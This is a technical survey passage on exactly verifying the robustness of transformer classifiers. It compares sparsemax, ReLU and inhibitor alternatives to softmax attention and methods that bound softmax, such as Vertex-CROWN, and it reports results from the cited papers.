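A transformer represents its input as a list of n tokens, such as words, image patches or time steps, with one vector hᵢ per token. An attention layer lets each token collect information from the others. It first computes three affine functions of every token's vector, called the query qᵢ, the key kᵢ and the value vᵢ. It then computes

sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d (the scores)

(aᵢ₁, …, aᵢₙ) = softmax(sᵢ₁, …, sᵢₙ) (the weights)

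oᵢ = aᵢ₁v₁ + … + aᵢₙvₙ (the output),

where d is the length of the query and key vectors. A layer usually runs several such computations, called heads, side by side.

The shortcuts for the output softmax rely on the order of the scores or on a threshold for one probability. Inside attention, the exact weights matter. Suppose two tokens have values 0 and 10. If the second token's score is 0.4 higher, its weight is 0.60 and the output is 6.0. If its score is 2.2 higher, its weight is 0.90 and the output is 9.0, although the order of the scores is the same.

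### Sparsemax

Martins and Astudillo (2016), in *From Softmax to Sparsemax*, proposed a piecewise-linear alternative. Sparsemax maps a vector of scores u to the closest vector whose components are non-negative and add up to 1. The result has a simple form:

pᵢ = max(0, uᵢ − τ),

where τ is the one threshold that makes the weights add up to 1. To find it, sort the scores from largest to smallest, u₍₁₎ ≥ … ≥ u₍ₙ₎, and take the largest k for which

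1 + k u₍ₖ₎ > u₍₁₎ + … + u₍ₖ₎.

Sparsemax gives positive weights to the k highest scores, where k is the largest value for which 1 + k·u₍ₖ₎ > u₍₁₎ + … + u₍ₖ₎. It subtracts the threshold τ = (u₍₁₎ + … + u₍ₖ₎ − 1)/k from each of these scores and sets the other weights to zero. For scores of 1, 0.6 and −0.5, the condition holds for k = 2 (2.2 > 1.6) but fails for k = 3 (−0.5 < 1.1). The threshold is therefore 0.3, and the weights are 0.7, 0.3 and 0. Softmax would give 0.53, 0.35 and 0.12.

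The sparsemax threshold τ and the weights are both affine functions of the scores once the set of tokens with positive weight is fixed. Each non-empty set of tokens gives one piece, so sparsemax over 10 tokens has 1,023 pieces.

With two scores, t and 0, the first weight is

clip((t + 1)/2, 0, 1),

which is a hard-sigmoid that turns flat at ±1. Softmax gives σ(t). The gap is largest at t = 1, where sparsemax has already reached 1 and the sigmoid is at 0.73, a difference of 0.27. With more tokens the gap can be much larger. If one of 10 scores is 1 and the others are 0, sparsemax puts all the weight on the first token, while softmax gives it 0.23. Sparsemax is therefore a poor surrogate for a trained softmax network that stays in use. It suits a designer who trains the network with sparsemax and deploys that version.

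Sparsemax belongs to the α-entmax family, which also includes softmax as the limit α → 1. *AdaSplash-2* (Gonçalves, Pitorro et al., 2026) reports that language models trained with α-entmax attention match softmax on short texts and do substantially better on long ones. However, only sparsemax (α = 2) is piecewise linear. *Adaptively Sparse Transformers* (2019) notes that other values of α add curvature. With α = 1.5, for example, each weight is the square of a ReLU.

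### Encoding a sparsemax transformer

Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Are Transformers More Robust?*, encoded a whole sparsemax transformer for the solver Gurobi and searched for the smallest input change that alters its classification. They wrote the sorting algorithm out as constraints. For each vector of n scores, their encoding has four parts:

1. An n × n matrix P of binary variables, with a single 1 in each row and column, rearranges the scores as û = Pu. The constraints ûᵢ ≥ ûᵢ₊₁ force the result to be in order.
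2. For each k, the quantity ρₖ = 1 + kûₖ − (û₁ + … + ûₖ) measures whether the condition above holds. A binary variable ζₖ must be 1 when ρₖ is positive and 0 otherwise.
3. The number of positive weights is ζ₁ + … + ζₙ. Multiplying τ by this number must give the sum of the selected scores minus 1. Both factors vary, so this constraint is quadratic.
4. Each weight is max(0, uᵢ − τ), which the solver encodes like a ReLU.

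To make step 2 work, Liao and colleagues require ρₖ to be at least 0.000001 whenever ζₖ = 1. No setting of ζₖ then allows a ρₖ between 0 and 0.000001, so the solver misses inputs that produce one. The gap is tiny but unnecessary, because when ρₖ is exactly 0, the kth score equals the threshold, and τ is the same whether or not that score is counted. The encoding could therefore allow both values of ζₖ when ρₖ = 0 and cover every input.

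Liao and colleagues avoid the division in layer normalisation by using a linearised version. It subtracts the mean and multiplies by trained constants, so it is an affine map. Their feedforward layers use ReLU.

A much smaller encoding of sparsemax is possible. Since only one τ makes the weights add up to 1, the solver can treat τ as an unknown and require

pᵢ = max(0, uᵢ − τ) for every i, and p₁ + … + pₙ = 1.

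This encoding needs n binary variables and no sorting, division or quadratic constraint. The threshold always lies between the highest score minus 1 and the highest score minus 1/n, which gives the bounds the ReLU encoding requires. For two heads and 10 tokens, steps 1 and 2 use 2 × 10 × (100 + 10) = 2,200 binary variables, most of the roughly 2,500 in the problem Liao and colleagues report. The shorter encoding, which they did not test, would replace these variables and those for step 4 with 200.

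### The products that remain

Neither encoding makes the network piecewise linear. The queries, keys and values all depend on the input, so each score qᵢ · kⱼ is quadratic in the input. So the weights are piecewise quadratic, and multiplying them by the values gives a piecewise cubic output. A second attention layer can raise the degree to nine. The verification problem is therefore a mixed-integer quadratically constrained program rather than a mixed-integer linear one, because it contains products of variables.

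A solver typically encloses each of these products, w = xy, between flat surfaces over the current ranges of x and y. If both variables lie between −1 and 1, the enclosure allows any w from −1 to 1 at x = y = 0, where the true product is 0. The largest error is the width of one range times the width of the other, divided by 4. Splitting one range in half halves this error, but no finite number of splits removes it, unlike with a ReLU.

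The tie that prevents splitting from working on sigmoid networks can thus occur here too. For example, x² − 2xy + y² ≥ 0 always holds, with equality whenever x = y, but a solver that bounds the three products separately can prove only a lower bound slightly below zero, however small it makes the ranges.

Replacing softmax still has a theoretical benefit. A sparsemax transformer with affine normalisation uses only addition, multiplication and comparison, so by Tarski's theorem an algorithm can verify it exactly. No such guarantee is known for softmax. The general algorithms are far too slow for networks, so in practice the solver splits ranges and stops at a numerical tolerance.

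### Lane-departure warnings

Liao and colleagues tested their method on networks that predict whether a car is about to leave its lane to the left, to the right or not at all, and estimate when any departure will happen. The input covers one second of highway driving in ten steps, each with 14 features such as speed and distance from the lane's centre. The transformers have two heads with vectors of length 4. The plain networks used for comparison replace attention with another small feedforward network.

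The table gives classification accuracy with linearised normalisation.

| Network | One layer | Two layers |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, sparsemax | 98.31% | 98.52% |
| Transformer, softmax | 97.95% | 98.61% |
| Plain network, ReLU | 97.46% | 97.89% |

Sparsemax was 0.36 points better than softmax with one layer and 0.09 points worse with two. Sparsemax and softmax were similarly close with ordinary normalisation and with none, so sparsemax did not clearly reduce performance on this task.

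Liao and colleagues used two techniques to speed up the solver on the one-layer sparsemax transformer. The first computes a range for each attention weight. A weight is lowest when its own score is lowest and all the others are highest, and it is highest in the reverse case. If two scores both lie between −0.1 and 0.1, each weight must lie between 0.4 and 0.6. These ranges were usually about a tenth as wide as the default range from 0 to 1. The second technique searches the smallest perturbations first, then larger ones in steps. Each search covers narrower input ranges, and the solver can stop as soon as it finds the closest counterexample.

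| Method | Mean time | Longest time |
|---|---|---|
| Neither technique | 2,367 s | 3,603 s |
| Standard interval arithmetic | 1,704 s | 3,605 s |
| Interval arithmetic with sparsemax ranges | 950 s | 2,937 s |
| Steps of 0.005 | 278 s | 1,277 s |
| Steps of 0.01 | 794 s | 1,557 s |
| Sparsemax ranges and steps of 0.005 | 297 s | 1,413 s |
| Sparsemax ranges and steps of 0.01 | 223 s | 644 s |

Together the techniques cut the mean time from 2,367 to 223 seconds. The solver stopped after an hour, so the true speedup is probably larger. But the averages cover only five inputs, too few to show which step size is best or whether the sparsemax ranges still help once the search uses steps of 0.005.

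Liao and colleagues trained five sparsemax transformers and five plain networks and tested the robustness of each on 20 inputs, allowing the features to change by a total of up to 0.01. The solver proved the plain networks robust in all 100 cases but the transformers in only 69. In the other 31, the smallest change that altered the classification averaged 0.0041. The transformers' advantage in ordinary accuracy was less than one point, so a designer who wants proofs of robustness would do better with the plain network here. In an earlier comparison of one network of each kind, the transformer was more robust on 26 inputs, less robust on 32 and equally robust on two.

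The experiment includes no softmax transformer, so it does not show whether attention or sparsemax caused the weakness. Sparsemax may contribute, since it can react more sharply than softmax to changes in the scores. If k tokens have positive weight, a small increase in one of their scores raises that token's weight by 1 − 1/k times the increase. For softmax, the factor is at most 1/4.

These networks have about 1,600 neurons, and only the last of the ten time steps could change. That restriction removes most of the difficulty. In a one-layer transformer, 81 of the 100 scores in each head are constant because neither token changes. Another 18 are linear because each is the product of a constant vector and a varying one. Only the last token's score with itself is quadratic. If every time step could change, all 100 scores would be quadratic.

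Later work confirms that size is the main limit. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) describes the method as exact but less scalable than those that bound attention approximately. A thesis, *Mixed-Integer Non-linear Formulation for Optimisation over Trained Transformer Models*, uses a more general formulation that allows other nonlinear constraints. This formulation solved problems with small transformers in under three minutes, but larger ones quickly became intractable.

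### ReLU attention and SimA

A simpler replacement applies a ReLU to each score separately. Wortsman, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Replacing softmax with ReLU in Vision Transformers*, use

aᵢⱼ = ReLU(sᵢⱼ) / n.

The number of tokens n is fixed for a given image size, so dividing by n is multiplication by a constant. Earlier attempts without this factor lost accuracy. With it, small to large vision transformers trained on ImageNet-21k approached or matched softmax for the same amount of compute. The main models also normalise the queries and keys, which adds a division, but removing that step made little difference at the sizes tested.

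ReLU attention needs one binary variable per score, and each weight depends only on its own score. A head's weights don't have to add up to 1, so they can all be zero. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) studies a task in which most tokens need no information from other tokens. Softmax weights must still add up to 1 for those tokens, and the trained softmax model put nearly all the weight on the first token. A ReLU model solved the task about as well without doing this. If a verifier can prove that all of a token's scores in a head stay negative, the head's output for that token is zero, and the verifier can drop the products of those weights with the values.

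The evidence for language models is less favourable. *Sliced ReLU attention* (2025) trained a 24-layer language model with a variant of ReLU attention, and the softmax version reached a lower loss.

An older proposal, *SimA* (Abbasi Koohpayegani and Pirsiavash, 2022), removes the nonlinear function from the attention weights. It divides each component of the queries by the sum of its absolute values over all tokens, does the same for the keys, and multiplies the resulting matrices directly by the values. In DeiT-S, a vision transformer with 22 million parameters, this matched softmax's accuracy of 79.8%. Also replacing GELU with ReLU in the feedforward layers lowered accuracy by 0.2 points. SimA was designed for small devices on which exponentials are slow. It is less convenient for a verifier than ReLU attention because the sums it divides by depend on the input.

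The table also includes two results from other work. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) trained language models the size of GPT-2 small with softmax and with sparsemax. *Interpret Vision Transformers as ConvNets with Dynamic Convolutions* (2023) tested scaled ReLU attention in two image classifiers.

| Replacement | Network and measure | Softmax | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparsemax | GPT-2-sized model, loss (lower is better) | 3.134 | 3.197 |
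| Scaled ReLU | DeiT-S, accuracy | 80.53% | 80.03% |
| Scaled ReLU | Swin-T, accuracy | 80.13% | 80.24% |
| SimA | DeiT-S, accuracy | 79.8% | 79.8% |
| SimA, with ReLU for GELU | DeiT-S, accuracy | 79.8% | 79.6% |

Replacing softmax with sparsemax raised the language model's loss by 2%, more than most of the activation swaps in earlier sections. Replacing GELU as well, with leaky ReLU (which has a small positive slope for negative inputs), left the loss almost unchanged at 3.197. The classifiers lost at most half a point.

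### Staying close to a trained softmax

All these replacements change the attention weights substantially, so the network has to be trained with them. *LENS* (2026) replaces softmax with a small learned network. Accuracy fell only slightly when the rest of the transformer's parameters were retrained too, but much more when those parameters were frozen.

A designer who cannot retrain the model would need a closer approximation to softmax. *Approximating Softmax in Pretrained LLMs* (Zhu, Hu and Kozlowski, 2026) divides the range of each token's scores into 21 intervals, shorter near the highest score, and interpolates the weights within them. This raised perplexity by only 0.008% without retraining. However, the breakpoints are not fixed, because the interval lengths depend on the range of the scores, and the weights still have to be divided by their sum.

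A fixed grid would avoid the first problem. Subtracting the highest score, which is a piecewise-linear operation, leaves exponentials of numbers that are never positive. By the segment formula, fitting exp(z) for all z ≤ 0 takes about 0.5/√ε segments, or 16 for an error of 0.001. With that error and 10 tokens, each weight would be within about 0.011 of softmax. Writing the division p = y/S as the product pS = y gives a mixed-integer quadratic problem, the same class as sparsemax attention, but with many more segments. This approach could support a transfer argument for a smooth transformer in use, though none of the works discussed here uses it.

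### Removing the products

One form of attention avoids products altogether. Brännvall and Stoian (2023), in *The Inhibitor*, designed it for encrypted computation, where multiplying two variables is expensive. It measures how far apart a query and a key are by adding up absolute differences, then subtracts the result from the value:

Zᵢⱼ = (1/γ) Σₖ |qᵢₖ − kⱼₖ|

oᵢₖ = Σⱼ ReLU(vⱼₖ − Zᵢⱼ),

where γ is a constant. A token whose key is close to the query passes its value on almost unchanged, and a distant one contributes nothing. Absolute values and ReLUs are piecewise linear, so the layer is too. If the normalisation layers are also affine, an ordinary MILP verifier can handle the whole transformer.

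In small transformers, Brännvall and Stoian found no significant difference between inhibitor attention and ordinary attention on four tasks. On handwritten digits, for example, accuracy was 97.9% with inhibitor attention and 98.2% with ordinary attention. In *InhibiDistilbert*, Zhang and Brannvall (2025) distilled DistilBERT, a six-layer language model, into a version with inhibitor attention. Accuracy on film reviews was unchanged at 92.8%, but the average over a broader set of language tasks fell from 77.0 to 74.5. The largest drop was on judging whether sentences are grammatical, from 51.3 to 40.0.

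Inhibitor attention has a very large number of linear pieces, because each pair of tokens needs an absolute value and a ReLU for every component of the vectors. This gives up to 1,600 binary choices per layer at the size of the lane-departure transformer, and about 25 million per layer for DistilBERT's 12 heads of dimension 64 with a text of 128 tokens. In a small input region, many of these functions would have inputs of fixed sign and need no binary choice. However, no work discussed here has run an exact verifier on inhibitor attention, ReLU attention or SimA.

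Besides Liao and colleagues, Somani verified parts of a sparsemax transformer with about 8,000 parameters. These parts choose the closing quotation mark or bracket for a text, and each proof covers a list of 128 inputs. For a GPT-2-sized model, products of variables made the direct encoding intractable. Somani therefore removed the model's normalisation layers and replaced the attention heads in the part to be verified with fixed programs, which choose positions from the tokens and their order. The attention weights are then constants for a given text, so no products of variables remain.

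The verifier proved that this part chooses the right quotation mark for all 1,280 listed prompts, and that the choice stays the same when each component of the vector just before the output changes by up to 0.01. The checks took 67 seconds in total. Running the network on each prompt would also have established the first result, and the changes in the second occur after attention has finished. The proof therefore doesn't cover how attention responds to continuous changes in its input, which is where the products cause difficulty.

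## Bounding softmax inside attention without replacing it

As with sigmoid and GELU, a verifier can leave the trained network unchanged and bound the softmax in each attention layer, so any proof applies to the deployed transformer. Tight bounds are harder to find for softmax because each attention weight depends on all of a token's scores.

### Splitting softmax into steps

*Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) presented the first method for verifying transformers. The method splits softmax into four steps: exponentiate each score, add the exponentials, take the reciprocal of the sum, and multiply each exponential by it. The exponential is convex, and so is the reciprocal for positive inputs, so a chord bounds each from above and a tangent from below. Planes bound the products, including those between queries and keys and between attention weights and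 values.

The lower line for the exponential has to stay positive, because otherwise the lower bound on the sum could reach zero and the sum's reciprocal would have no upper bound. A tangent at d is positive at a score's lowest value, l, only when d < l + 1. Shi and colleagues therefore place the tangent at the midpoint of the range or at l + 0.99, whichever is lower. For a score between 0 and 4, the line reaches only 10.8 at 4, where the exponential is 54.6.

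The errors add up even on narrow ranges. For three tokens whose scores each lie between 0 and 1, the largest possible weight is e/(e + 2) ≈ 0.576, reached when one token's score is 1 and the others are 0. The steps above give an upper bound of 1.03, although a softmax weight can never exceed 1. The tangents give a lower bound of 2.47 on the sum of exponentials, whose true minimum is 3, and the chord and the plane add further error.

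Shi and colleagues tested their method on small sentiment classifiers, allowing every component of one word's vector to change by up to ε. The table compares the largest ε for which they could prove that the classification stays the same with an upper limit, which they found by searching the vocabulary for the nearest word that changes the classification. Both are averages over ten sentences.

| Dataset | Layers | Proved ε | Upper limit | Proved share |
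|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 1 | 0.043 | 0.155 | 27% |
| Yelp | 2 | 0.013 | 0.161 | 8% |
| Yelp | 3 | 0.006 | 0.187 | 3% |
| SST | 1 | 0.036 | 0.111 | 32% |
| SST | 2 | 0.024 | 0.105 | 23% |
| SST | 3 | 0.014 | 0.101 | 13% |

The true limit may be lower than the upper limit in the table, since a vector that matches no real word could change the classification at a smaller ε. But the upper limit hardly changes with depth while the proved ε falls by more than half, so the bounds probably get looser with each layer.

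Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues (2021), in *Fast and precise certification of transformers*, used zonotopes instead and reported average radii 28 times larger than the previous state of the art. They also proved robustness when every word in a long text can be replaced by any of its synonyms, which is closer to a real attack than a small change to one vector. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, describe the zonotope method as faster than Shi and colleagues' backward method but no better at proving properties. The two papers may be comparing against different versions of Shi and colleagues' method, some faster and others more precise.

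Later work bounded softmax more directly. *GaLileo* (2024) treats it as one function of many variables and obtains radii up to 3.24 times those of Shi and colleagues in similar time. The convex bounds of Wei and colleagues also apply here. Both methods bound the attention weights without accounting for how the rest of the network uses them.

### The worst case is at a corner

*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) bounds attention's contribution to the margin instead of bounding the individual attention weights. Suppose the verifier has already replaced the later layers with a linear lower bound on the margin. This bound then includes a sum over tokens, in which each token's attention weight multiplies an amount determined by its value vector. Let cⱼ be a lower bound on that amount for token j. Because attention weights are never negative, replacing each amount with cⱼ still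 gives a valid lower bound on the margin.

The verifier also has a range for each score, from ℓⱼ to uⱼ. For one row of attention with K tokens, the remaining problem is to find the smallest value of

c₁a₁ + … + c_K a_K, where (a₁, …, a_K) = softmax(s₁, …, s_K),

over all scores within their ranges. Writing yⱼ = exp(sⱼ) turns this into

R = (c₁y₁ + … + c_K y_K) / (y₁ + … + y_K).

Now fix every y except yᵢ. Let A be the sum of cⱼyⱼ over the other tokens, and let D be the sum of their yⱼ, which is positive. Then

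R = (cᵢyᵢ + A) / (yᵢ + D)

dR/dyᵢ = (cᵢD − A) / (yᵢ + D)².

The numerator of the derivative does not contain yᵢ, so its sign is the same across the whole range. As yᵢ grows, R therefore always rises, falls or stays constant, so moving yᵢ to one of the two ends of its range does not increase R. If we start from any minimum and do this for each token in turn, we reach a corner of the box, where every score is at its lowest or highest value, and R is still at its minimum.

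A box with K scores has 2ᴷ corners, but nearly all can be ruled out. R is a weighted average of cᵢ and A/D, so cᵢD − A is positive exactly when cᵢ is greater than R. At a minimum with value ρ, every token with cᵢ below ρ must therefore have its highest score, and every token with cᵢ above ρ must have its lowest. A token with cᵢ equal to ρ can have either.

After sorting the tokens by coefficient, the verifier only has to check K + 1 corners. It starts with every score at its lowest, then raises the first token's score to its highest, then the second's, and so on. With 128 tokens, that is 129 corners instead of about 3 × 10³⁸. Keeping running totals reduces each check to a single division, so sorting takes most of the time.

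### An example with three tokens

Take the three tokens from before, with scores between 0 and 1, and let their coefficients be −2, −1 and 9. Each exponential lies between 1 and e ≈ 2.718. There are four corners to check:

| Tokens with the highest score | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| none | (−2 − 1 + 9) / 3 | 2.000 |
| first | (−2e − 1 + 9) / (e + 2) | 0.543 |
| first and second | (−2e − e + 9) / (2e + 1) | 0.131 |
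| all | (−2e − e + 9e) / (3e) | 2.000 |

The minimum is 0.131, so this part of the margin is always positive. As expected, the two tokens with the highest scores have coefficients below 0.131, and the third token has one above it.

Bounding each weight separately would not prove this. Every weight lies between 0.155 and 0.576, and choosing the worst value for each gives −2(0.576) − 0.576 + 9(0.155) ≈ −0.33. The weights cannot take these values together, because they would add up to 1.31 instead of 1. Requiring them to add up to 1 improves the bound to −0.02, which is still negative because the first weight can be 0.576 while the third is 0.155. In the actual softmax, the first weight reaches 0.576 only when both other scores are at their lowest, and the third weight is then 0.212.

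### Results on image classifiers

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi added this calculation to CROWN, a standard method that substitutes linear bounds backwards through a network, and named the result Vertex-CROWN. They first tested it on digit classifiers with attention followed by a linear output layer. Each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, could change by up to ε. The table gives the share of correctly classified images proved robust.

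| Task | Tokens | ε | CROWN | Vertex-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 16 | 0.02 | 73.8% | 91.6% |
| 0 or 1 | 16 | 0.03 | 20.3% | 77.8% |
| 0 or 1 | 16 | 0.05 | 0.2% | 26.0% |
| 0 or 1 | 49 | 0.03 | 46.5% | 92.5% |
| all ten digits | 16 | 0.02 | 3.3% | 12.9% |
| all ten digits | 16 | 0.03 | 0.1% | 1.2% |

The improvement is large when the network only has to tell 0 from 1, an easy task on which the networks are more than 99% accurate. With ten digits, accuracy is 87.5% and neither method can prove many images robust, since a proof has to rule out nine other classes instead of one.

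The gains were also smaller in a full transformer block, which adds a feedforward network after the attention. On Fashion-MNIST, certified accuracy at ε = 0.02 rose from 5.6% to 14.0% for a network with 70.8% clean accuracy. At ε = 0.01 it rose only from 45.6% to 48.4%. These figures come from a hybrid that runs both methods and keeps the better bound for each rival class.

The corner calculation takes about 0.0002 seconds per image on a similar digit classifier, but computing the score ranges and coefficients takes about a second. The hybrid therefore takes roughly ten times as long as CROWN alone.

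Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi also compared Vertex-CROWN with two stronger methods on small attention blocks. α-CROWN adjusts the slopes of its linear bounds for each query, and α,β-CROWN adds branch and bound. They limited α,β-CROWN to 600 seconds per query. Each cell shows the share of queries proved and the average time.

| Block | ε | α-CROWN | Branch and bound | Vertex-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
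| 4 tokens, width 16 | 0.05 | 50.0%, 1.5 s | 50.0%, 268 s | 62.5%, 0.03 s |
| 4 tokens, width 32 | 0.03 | 25.0%, 1.8 s | 29.2%, 395 s | 50.0%, 0.04 s |
| With residual connection | 0.03 | 41.0%, 3.7 s | not reported | 33.7%, 0.07 s |
| With residual connection | 0.05 | 6.7%, 3.7 s | not reported | 16.3%, 0.07 s |

The first two rows cover only 24 queries each, so the difference between 62.5% and 50.0% is three queries. The difference in speed is much clearer. Branch and bound found no counterexamples in these tests, and every query it did not prove ended without an answer or with an error. More time might have let it prove some of them. One could also combine the two approaches, because splitting the input region narrows the score ranges, which tightens the corner bound.

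### What the score ranges leave out

The corner calculation is exact for a box of independent score ranges and fixed coefficients. No valid method that uses only this information can give a higher lower bound, because it has to cover the worst corner too. But the result is not exact for the network, where all the scores depend on the same input and may not reach their worst values together.

Suppose that in the three-token example the first two scores always add up to 1. Then they can't both be 1, so the true minimum is 0.543 instead of 0.131. If the third coefficient were 8 instead of 9, the corner calculation would give −0.02 and the proof would fail, even though the true minimum would be 0.33.

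The fixed coefficients are another source of error. Each cⱼ is the token's lowest possible contribution, but the inputs that produce it may not also produce the worst scores. In a tiny network with one row of attention, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi measured a remaining gap of 0.205 between the bound and the true minimum. The coefficients accounted for 0.157 of this and the independent score ranges for 0.048. With several rows, the verifier also adds up worst cases that may occur at different inputs, and any later nonlinear layers need bounds of their own. All the networks tested had a single transformer block, so it is unclear how much a better softmax bound would help in a deeper network.

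Tighter score ranges require better bounds on the products of queries and keys. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* presents BuFFeT, a method that combines two valid planes for each product and adjusts the mixture to suit the query. In six-layer transformers, BuFFeT proved robustness to changes up to 3.6 times as large as Shi and colleagues' method could, but its optimised version took 33 to 97 times as long across the models tested. Huang and colleagues mix the same two planes and also report larger gains in deeper layers.

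### Keeping softmax or replacing it

Bounding softmax suits an auditor, who cannot change the model, and it works on larger networks than exact encodings do. In the BuFFeT experiments, the optimised version took about three to five minutes per query on TinyBERT, a four-layer language model. The exact sparsemax method took about as long on the one-layer lane-departure transformer. However, the two sets of experiments tested different properties, and the language-model tests changed only one word at a time.

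The drawback is that a failed proof leaves open whether the network is robust. On Fashion-MNIST at ε = 0.02, the network classified 70.8% of the images correctly, and the hybrid proved robustness for 14.0% of all images. Each of the other 56.8% may have an adversarial example, or may be robust but need a tighter proof.

Replacing softmax with sparsemax would not fully solve this in practice, because the products in attention remain. Designers therefore have less reason to replace softmax in attention than to replace a smooth activation in a feedforward network, unless they also remove the products.
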